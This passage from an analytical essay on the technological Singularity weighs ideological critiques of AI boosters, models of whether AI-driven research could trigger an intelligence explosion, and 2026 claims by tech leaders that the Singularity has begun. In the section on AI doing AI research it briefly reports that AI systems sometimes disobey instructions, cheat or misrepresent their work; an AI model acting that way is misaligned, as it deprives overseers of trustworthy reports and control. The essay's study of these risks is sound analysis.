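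Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. That link alone does not show that later transhumanists share the attitudes of eugenicists. Truthdig quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists the possibility that less intellectually able people will have more children as a threat to humanity's future. The quotation is genuine, but in the same paper Bostrom notes that IQ scores had been rising and says he expects other developments to make the problem irrelevant first. Many advocates of enhancement also say that people should choose it for themselves, whereas eugenicists had people sterilised by force. Gebru and Torres doubt that enhancement and eugenics can be separated so clearly.

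Gebru and Torres's argument about engineering doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test whether a device with a stated purpose serves that purpose. But nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do anything, so they think such a machine can't be made safe. They recommend systems with well-defined uses. Companies can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, but passing those tests doesn't show that the system is safe for every other use.

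Gebru and Torres think the story of AGI benefits the companies and their funders. A company that says it is protecting humanity from a future machine can call itself a safety organisation while avoiding responsibility for the harm its current products do to workers and users.

How much the ideology drives the race is less clear. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits. The best evidence for ideological influence comes from the early years, when AGI earned nobody any money. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Now that companies can sell AI to many customers, they would probably keep building it even if everyone involved stopped believing in the Singularity.

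### Becker and Lanier on who benefits

The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among Silicon Valley's billionaires. It reduces every problem to a technical one, justifies endless growth for their companies, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Becker thinks the ideology serves the billionaires by making their businesses seem essential to humanity's future and giving them an excuse to neglect present problems.

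Becker also argues that many of the promised technologies, such as uploading and cities on Mars, are unlikely or impossible. These arguments need checking separately from his account of the billionaires' motives. He finished the book before the AI systems of 2026 existed, so his doubts about AI are the most likely to be out of date.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, has criticised this way of thinking since at least 2000. In an interview quoted by The Frailest Thing, he says technical people rejected traditional religion and then recreated "versions of those old religious superstitions". Geraci quotes his complaint that books on the Singularity are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture are in evangelical bookshops. Geraci's own findings are more mixed. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books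 he calls Apocalyptic AI, but many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

Lanier's more original objection is that the story hides the people whose work the machines depend on. A translation program learns from millions of sentences that human translators wrote. If everyone describes the result as the work of a new kind of mind, the translators seem to have contributed nothing, and the company that owns the computers keeps the money. Lanier works for Microsoft, one of the companies that profit in this way, so it is harder to dismiss his criticism as self-serving.

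He also warned that a machine can seem intelligent because people have lowered their standards. This warning is a good reason to distrust a test that depends on a machine's charm in conversation, but it matters much less when a program has to run or a proof has to be valid.

### What these criticisms can and cannot show

To judge a belief false because of its origin is to commit the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed that God had designed the solar system geometrically. This belief led him in 1596 to fit the planets' orbits around the five regular solids, which was a mistake. It also helped keep him at the work that produced his three laws of planetary motion, which astronomers still use. His religious motive was the same in both cases, but he needed Tycho Brahe's observations to find the laws.

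In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan makes a similar reply about emotional appeal. Atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that.

The origin of a belief matters when we rely on the believer's word. If Kurzweil would have predicted a Singularity in 2045 whatever his charts showed, his confidence is not evidence that it will happen, and we have to judge the charts ourselves. A company's word is likewise weaker evidence for a forecast in which it has a financial interest.

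In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci went further and suggested that people should doubt these forecasts because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But how much doubt is justified depends on whether we compare them with religious prophecies of the end, which have a terrible record, or with forecasts of new machines, which have a mixed one. Geraci admits that Kurzweil and Moravec at least have measurable progress on their side. To show how far AI still had to go, he cited Google's software for suggesting short email replies, which AI has since far surpassed.

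Brennan objects to the TESCREAL label mainly because it groups people who disagree sharply. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Brennan grants that they share some assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future, and compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, who all accept elections. The label can help an outsider understand these shared assumptions, but it is a poor guide to what any one person wants. Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research, is closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is.

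Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. Suppose AI might kill everyone within 30 years. Lowering that risk by one percentage point would save an average of about 80 million people who are alive today, so nobody needs longtermism to think it worthwhile. Moral theory matters much more when the probabilities are tiny. Truthdig cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain $10^{58}$ digital people. Even if an action lowered the risk of losing them by only one part in $10^{40}$, the expected gain would be

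$$10^{58} \times 10^{-40} = 10^{18} \text{ people,}$$

more than a hundred million times the present population. Torres fears that people who reason this way could justify almost any sacrifice today. Brennan replies that most of them regard such results as paradoxes to avoid, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them.

Yudkowsky's pessimism is also a problem for the religious reading, since a belief that everyone will die offers little comfort. Critics can answer that apocalypses have always included disaster. A 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council points out that in stories about AI, as in many religious ones, upheaval comes before the new Eden. But if both hope and dread count as signs of the religion, critics ought to say which attitude to superintelligence would not count. The comparison is also weak because Yudkowsky wants governments to prevent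 the disaster by agreeing a treaty to stop the dangerous research, whereas people in the Book of Revelation cannot prevent the Last Judgement.

One ideological objection, that the public has not consented, would remain even if the forecasts were right. In October 2026 Torres wrote that a tiny community was trying to decide the future of about 8.3 billion people, virtually none of whom want superintelligence to take over. Torres cites no survey of what people want, and some clearly do want it. But if a few companies really are close to building machines that could govern everyone, the lack of public consent is a much more serious problem than if they are deluding themselves.

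## Whether self-improvement can outrun diminishing returns

The motives of people who believe in a Singularity don't show whether machine intelligence could run away. The fate of the population curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026 is more useful. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in 1960. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

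$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The typical error was about 7%. They gave the date a margin of five and a half years and calculated that Napoleon, with the figures available in his day, could have predicted it to within 30 years.

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up. The three chose this kind of curve for people because they supposed that a larger population, able to communicate and work together, would be better at overcoming hazards and would therefore grow faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the result is the hyperbolic law $dN/dt = aN^2$.

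| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The forecast failed long before the date arrived. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by about 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 4% in 2002. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the late 1960s and then declined, falling below the required rate during the 1970s. The population itself took longer to fall below the curve because it had started above it. Umpleby titled a 1987 letter to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the population was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. It dropped below the curve a few years later.

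*End of the world in 2026?* faults the model for leaving out finite resources, but scarcity can't be the main reason population growth slowed, because birth rates fell furthest in countries with plenty of food and money. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes a loop in which more people produced more inventions, which supported more people. The loop broke when people stopped using their extra wealth to have more children. Even if they had kept having large families, population could not have followed the curve for long, since 4% a year is about as fast as any country has grown through births alone.

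Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by letting people turn money into researchers. A person takes twenty years to grow up before they can work, but a company can run as many copies of a program as its chips allow. That removes the limit that stopped population growth, but AI research may have others.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad uses the population curve to warn against assuming that fast growth will last. An intelligence explosion would have to continue until machines were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Thorstad cites a model of Nick Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

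One reason to expect diminishing returns is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, while those left are deep and wary. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

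The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research productivity in computer chips, the progress obtained from a given amount of research, fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, only because companies did about 18 times as much research. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more research than the last. AIs doing the research might be cleverer or remember more than people, but Thorstad replies that they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

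Bottlenecks are another reason self-improvement might slow down. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building a chip factory or a power station takes time, and one slow step is enough to hold up the others.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Chips overheat when engineers pack too many transistors into them, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits matter less for an explosion driven by software, which could run on existing chips, but such an explosion could not rely on ever better hardware to keep it going.

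Large increases in computing power have produced modest gains in performance. Thorstad reports that exponentially more computing power produced roughly linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in the fifty years to 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew by as much.

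Ord shows that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Researchers rate chess programs on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of winning against the same opponent. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad's point is harder to dismiss for weather forecasting, where forecasters can measure their errors in degrees or hours.

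Defenders have mostly replied by making weaker claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* gives up the most extreme scenarios but keeps the possibility of fast, dangerous gains. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a lecture based on a paper with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, Kirk-Giannini (2026) likewise separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version has better arguments behind it, and Kirk-Giannini considers it nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right to me, because a company or government that has to deal with machines a few times more capable than its staff would not be much reassured to know that they will never be a thousand times more capable.

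In the discussion below Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader objected more directly that standard models of economic growth already assume that ideas get harder to find, yet still predict runaway growth if machines can do the work of researchers. Another answered that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to ask for a strong argument. Both are right, and a simple model shows what that argument has to establish.

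### A model of the dispute

Let $A$ be the level of AI technology and $R$ the amount of research people and machines put into improving it. Suppose $A$ grows at the proportional rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

The constant $c$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. It is 1 if doubling research doubles the pace, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $R$ stays the same, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises, which is the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond.

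Now suppose AI does the research, and $A$ measures how efficiently the software runs. Doubling $A$ lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the time needed for the next by $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take the times shown below.

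| Doubling | $\lambda-\beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda-\beta = 0$ | $\lambda-\beta = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| All of them | about 41 months | no limit | no limit |

Ideas can get harder to find in every column. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, because the growing workforce then more than makes up for this difficulty, and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller.

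Chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip, at one doubling every two years, rose about three million times. For the growth rate to stay steady, $R^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ must have risen by the same factor, which makes $\lambda$ about five times as large as $\beta$. Progress would therefore have sped up enormously if the research workforce had grown in step with the transistor count, but doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the number of chip designers. The figures Thorstad uses are good evidence that diminishing returns exist, but poor evidence that they would keep progress from speeding up once the product could do the research.

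The model also assumes that $\beta$ never changes, so the pond never runs dry, and that a better system can start work on its successor immediately. Ord argues that the time needed to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time, probably has a minimum. If each round takes at least three months of training and yields at most one doubling, the first column is correct only up to the fifth doubling, after about 34 months, when the technology is 32 times better than at the start. After that, it can improve by a factor of at most 16 each year.

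If AI takes over the research, Ord broadly expects growth to speed up as machines replace people in the research loop, settle at a fast but steady exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. He thinks this is more likely than growth towards infinity. The ceiling might come from the limits of intelligence itself, but it could come much earlier, from the limits of neural networks or of the available training data.

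### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually express the balance as a single number, $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

One way to look for diminishing returns is to compare spending with test scores. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from \$52 billion in 2020 to a projected \$250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The paper concludes that this refutes the core mechanism of an intelligence explosion. The smaller gains don't refute it, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. People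 also did nearly all the research in those years, so the figures don't show what happens when AI does it.

Economists have made better estimates using the amount of computing a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

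| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

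Most of the central estimates of $r$ are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below 1. Of the earlier estimates, the one for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out what Ho and Whitfill's central values would mean. If AI did all the research, $r$ stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

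Tadepalli's own estimate compares growth in the efficiency of AI software, which has risen about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have risen about 2.4-fold. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07 on the logarithmic scale that growth calculations use. Tadepalli considers a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year for efficiency growth, which would give ratios from about 0.5 to about 2.3.

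Tadepalli also objects to the usual model because it treats research as a single quantity. In that model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all have to get done. AI can then improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do (efficiency).

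An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up with a vast number of AI workers waiting for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

Tadepalli calculated separate returns for capability and efficiency, and again 1 is the threshold. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs across their published ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, only the return for efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it partly reflects the width of those ranges. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

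All these calculations leave out the chips that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. An explosion may still be possible if small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and nobody has published enough data to show whether results from small models usually hold for large ones.

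Training data may also run short, because the supply of text on the Internet will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, however, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues think much of AI research has this advantage, since an AI can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. An AI doing biology experiments would have to wait for cells to grow.

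### AI systems doing AI research

The model begins with AI doing the research, and companies have moved a long way towards that. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

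METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR figures that Tadepalli cites, the time horizon of the leading models on software and research tasks doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or about every 131 days counting only from 2023. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, while the best systems now complete some that take experts hours or days.

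Tadepalli's estimate uses the faster trend. With the slower one, the return on capability would fall from about 3.5 to about 2.3, which is still well above 1. The return on efficiency would stay at 1.07, so the answer would hardly change. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the exact growth rate of time horizons removed almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion. Time horizons are very good evidence that AI is taking over research work, but weak evidence about whether that process will reinforce itself.

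According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can do in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done, and systems that score well on tests do not always make people more productive at work. When a system fails, a person has to step in, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

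There is less evidence about whether AI can invent something new. In an early trial that Chan and colleagues describe, an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The trial showed that AI can carry out every step of a small project, but not that it can find the kind of idea that makes the next generation of models much better.

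The difference between carrying out research and having good ideas matters for one of Tadepalli's assumptions. To turn time horizons into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that still required people. If people still did 10% of the work, their share would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after another. If no task can substitute for another, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 25 and then to more than 60.

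But a person may need only an afternoon to have a good idea, and a model that can do days of programming may still not have it. If invention is hard for reasons other than how long it takes, that part of the work could remain with people while horizons keep doubling, and the speed-up would stay near 10. However, AI systems have already produced better solutions than people to at least one problem in AI safety research, as Chan and colleagues report, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. So if invention is a bottleneck, it may be a temporary one.

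Even partial automation can make a difference. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close. They point out that progress would slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth of their present researchers, so it is reasonable to expect a much larger workforce to speed it up. If expert-level systems need about as much computing power as current ones, the chips that one leading company owns today could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

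### Whether institutions set the pace

Even if AI improved very quickly, people and organisations might take much longer to put it to use. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because they would have to wait for experiments, special materials and regulators' approval. Slow institutions are a good reason to doubt that a leap in AI would immediately transform medicine or manufacturing.

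The argument is much weaker against an explosion inside an AI company. The same organisation writes the software, trains the model and uses it to develop the next one, so it doesn't have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures or for customers to buy anything. Its managers could decide to move slowly, but competition gives them a reason not to. Outside institutions affect this loop mainly when they control something the company needs, such as chips and electricity, or when a government limits the research.

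Slow institutions could also make a fast explosion more dangerous. If a new system helps someone design a virus, the virus spreads by itself, while health services have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. If the Singularity means change outrunning human control, it requires only that capabilities grow faster than people can respond, which is more likely when responses are slow. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

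### Measurements that would settle more of it

The growth rate of efficiency is the most important input to measure. Tadepalli found that knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. But existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten. Tadepalli's main estimate is based on the falling prices of a few openly available models that reach the same score on a science exam. The leading AI companies could produce a much better estimate by recording how much computing each new model needs to do a fixed set of research tasks.

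AI companies could also publish how they divide their computing between running AI systems that do research and testing ideas. Chan and colleagues say that estimates of $r$ require this information, and that governments should consider making companies report it. A company could test the experiment bottleneck by taking a few dozen ideas that worked in small models, trying them in large ones and counting how many still helped. This would be expensive, but companies already run many such comparisons.

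Ord would also consider the generation time, especially how long companies take to train a new model and then improve it by having it practise on problems with checkable answers. If training still takes three months while each new model brings similar gains, growth can't accelerate for long. Researchers could also test models' originality by asking them to match human inventions too recent for the models to have learned about.

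Measurements can't prove that growth will continue to an explosion, because returns above 1 today may fall below it later. Returns below 1 may also rise above it. Ord therefore treats a measured value above 1 as limited evidence. Such a measurement would still help a government plan for the next few doublings, which matter more to it than what happens as $A$ approaches infinity. A company could also cause serious trouble without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

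## Dated forecasts and the claim that the Singularity has begun

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil predicted when superhuman machines would arrive long before anyone could measure the returns to AI research. Moravec did the same in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1962, 1965) | An ultraintelligent machine in 1978; later, more likely than not before the end of the century | Both dates passed without one |
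| Moravec (1988) | Hardware equal to the brain in a \$10 million supercomputer by 2010 and in a \$1,000 computer by 2030; robots with human intelligence common within fifty years | The hardware came early, by his estimate of the brain; the robots have until 2038 |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil (2005, 2024) | Human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by about 2045 | Neither date has arrived |

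Whether Moravec's hardware forecast came true depends on how much computing a brain does. He estimated about $10^{13}$ calculations per second, and by Kurzweil's data \$1,000 bought roughly ten times that in 2023. But Kurzweil's cautious estimate for the brain is $10^{16}$, a hundred times what \$1,000 bought that year.

Kurzweil often points to his record. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, meaning they came true within a year or two, for a score of 86%. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they judged about half of them true. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers judged most of them false.

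The near misses explain little of the difference, because Kurzweil would still have scored 78% without them. Most of it comes from how people read each prediction. For example, he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it. A grader who asks whether dictation software worked will score the prediction higher than one who asks whether most people used it. Someone grading his own predictions has an obvious reason to choose the easier question. The stricter question matters more for his later dates, because a merger by 2045 requires people to adopt the technology as well as invent it.

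### The declarations of 2026

In January 2026 Musk said that "we have entered the singularity". Kahn, who reports the remark, quotes no definition from him. Musk owns an AI company as well as Neuralink, and his case for implants depends on machines overtaking people soon.

Altman followed on a podcast released on 25 July, saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He described it as the moment he and others used to talk about, not very seriously, at lunch. The reporter, rather than Altman, defined the term as the point where AI can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be hard to control. Altman runs a company that needs investors and customers to believe in its technology, and in the same podcast he called some rivals' visions of the future "quite terrifying". The science site Mapping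 Ignorance rejected the claim outright on 5 August in *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026).

Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the Singularity "as of January 1st". They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but supported the claim with business data. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. The typical new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage.

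Stripe makes money when new businesses do well, so the Collisons had reason to present this growth as the start of an era. Kahn cites a separate analysis of official data that suggests the boom is real but mostly limited to one-person firms, which had increased by 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI tools that let someone run a company alone would explain this pattern, and such tools could be very useful without improving themselves.

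Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same claim at the International Monetary Fund in October. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also leads a company that sells AI, but he made a much weaker claim. He told a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the fastest change is still to come.

Then, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Taken literally, this moved the event from the present to the future in less than five months. Most likely, he uses the word loosely. In December he was thinking about models much smarter than people, which do not exist yet, whereas in July he seems to have meant only that something people had long talked about had become real.

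### Clark's lecture

Clark (2026) gave the most fully argued of these declarations on 17 October, in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, and published the text in *Import AI 477* as "Inside the Event Horizon". He defines the Singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. He told his audience that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", though in his introduction to the text he refers more cautiously to the Singularity's early stages.

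Clark quotes Vinge in support, but the passage is about what happens when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Clark's definition requires only that progress be fast, which is a much easier condition to meet, because people can struggle to keep up with a field even if no superhuman mind is working in it. The definition also includes no threshold, so two people with the same evidence could disagree about whether the Singularity had started.

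Much of his evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, although that doesn't mean they make ten times as much progress. In biology, he said, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and identify drug candidates, and AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves. He expects this to reverse the long decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

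Clark also cited test scores, according to *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！* (2026), an excited account by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan. On FrontierMath, a set of problems written by professional mathematicians, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94%. On a set of 50 unpublished physics problems, leading models found mistakes in several of the physicists' answers, and the final score after corrections was 98%. These results show how quickly AI's abilities have grown, but Clark's definition concerns the pace of science as a whole, which exams don't measure.

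Clark stands to gain a great deal if people believe him. Forbes put his fortune at \$15.5 billion in September, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time of the lecture, according to *Anthropic联合创始人* (2026), a report from the newswire Cailian Press. But he also asked for "unusual and serious rules" for AI, and in an interview with Bhatt (*Bangkok*) he said the law should require companies to disclose how they secure and test their systems. He would probably have left that out if he only wanted to raise the share price.

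### The \$44 trillion scenario

The lecture's most widely reported figure was that AI could raise annual US output to \$44 trillion by 2030, from just over \$30 trillion now. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026), Clark conceded that this "sounds very outlandish" but said it followed if the technology kept improving. The figure comes from a model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the results below, except for the average growth rates, which are calculated from them.

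| Scenario | Output in January 2030 | Gain over no AI | Average growth a year | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | \$33.6 trillion | none | 2% | not given |
| Modest | \$34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 2.4% | little change |
| Substantial | \$36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | \$44.4 trillion | 32% | 9% | nearly 12% |

Clark's figure comes from the extreme scenario. East Money's *Anthropic推演AI到2030年三种经济情景* (2026) notes that the economists say their scenarios are not forecasts and assign them no probabilities. The gain of nearly 50% reported in headlines is measured from today to 2030, so it includes some growth that would happen without AI.

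The scenario would also leave workers as a group no better off. Their share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and 45% of an economy that is 32% larger equals about 60% of what the economy would be without AI. Brown adds that the model ignores robots that could do physical work, which might raise the figure. It also ignores recessions, catastrophes caused by AI and political opposition to data centres, which might lower it.

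Growth in the extreme scenario speeds up over the four years and reaches about 15% a year by 2030. At a steady 15%, the economy would double every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.15} \approx 5 \text{ years,}$$

compared with every 35 years at 2%. (Xinzhiyuan's figure of 4.5 years treats a more exact rate of 15.4% as continuous growth.) On the web page *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's economists describe growth of this kind as faster than anything in economic history.

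Growth of 15% a year would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense. An economy that grew at that rate from 2030 would be about 16 times as large by 2050, but its size would be finite at every date. Output would become infinite at a finite date only if it followed a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The rise in growth from 2% to 15% resembles the early part of such a curve, but the model stops in 2030, so it gives no reason to think the growth rate would keep rising.

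### The year's proofs

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI has made discovery faster. In October, according to Kahn, OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's AI model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected spacing.

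In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within five hours of each other. The conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, implies that some easily defined quantities would take too many additions and multiplications to calculate in practice. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) treats that week as a sign that the Singularity is no longer just a forecast.

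Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years and on VP ≠ VNP for 47, so the problems AI solved were not easy ones that people had overlooked. The proofs also come close to meeting Clark's definition within mathematics. Kahn reports that people will need months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's October papers.

But AI should speed up discovery most in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and nobody has to wait for an experiment. New drugs still have to be tested in patients. Sanders mentions rentosertib, a drug for lung disease created with generative AI. The first patient in its current trial received a dose in September, and the organisers expect to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. Better AI might suggest the next drug in an afternoon, but it wouldn't do much to shorten a trial like this.

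### Whether prediction or control has failed

If the Singularity means accelerating change, it is odd to claim that it began on a particular date, because an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. Someone who accepts Kurzweil's picture has to point to the consequences instead. *kurzweilomics revisited*, an essay from the think tank FAI, gives an economic one, that income growth should speed up as the Singularity approaches.

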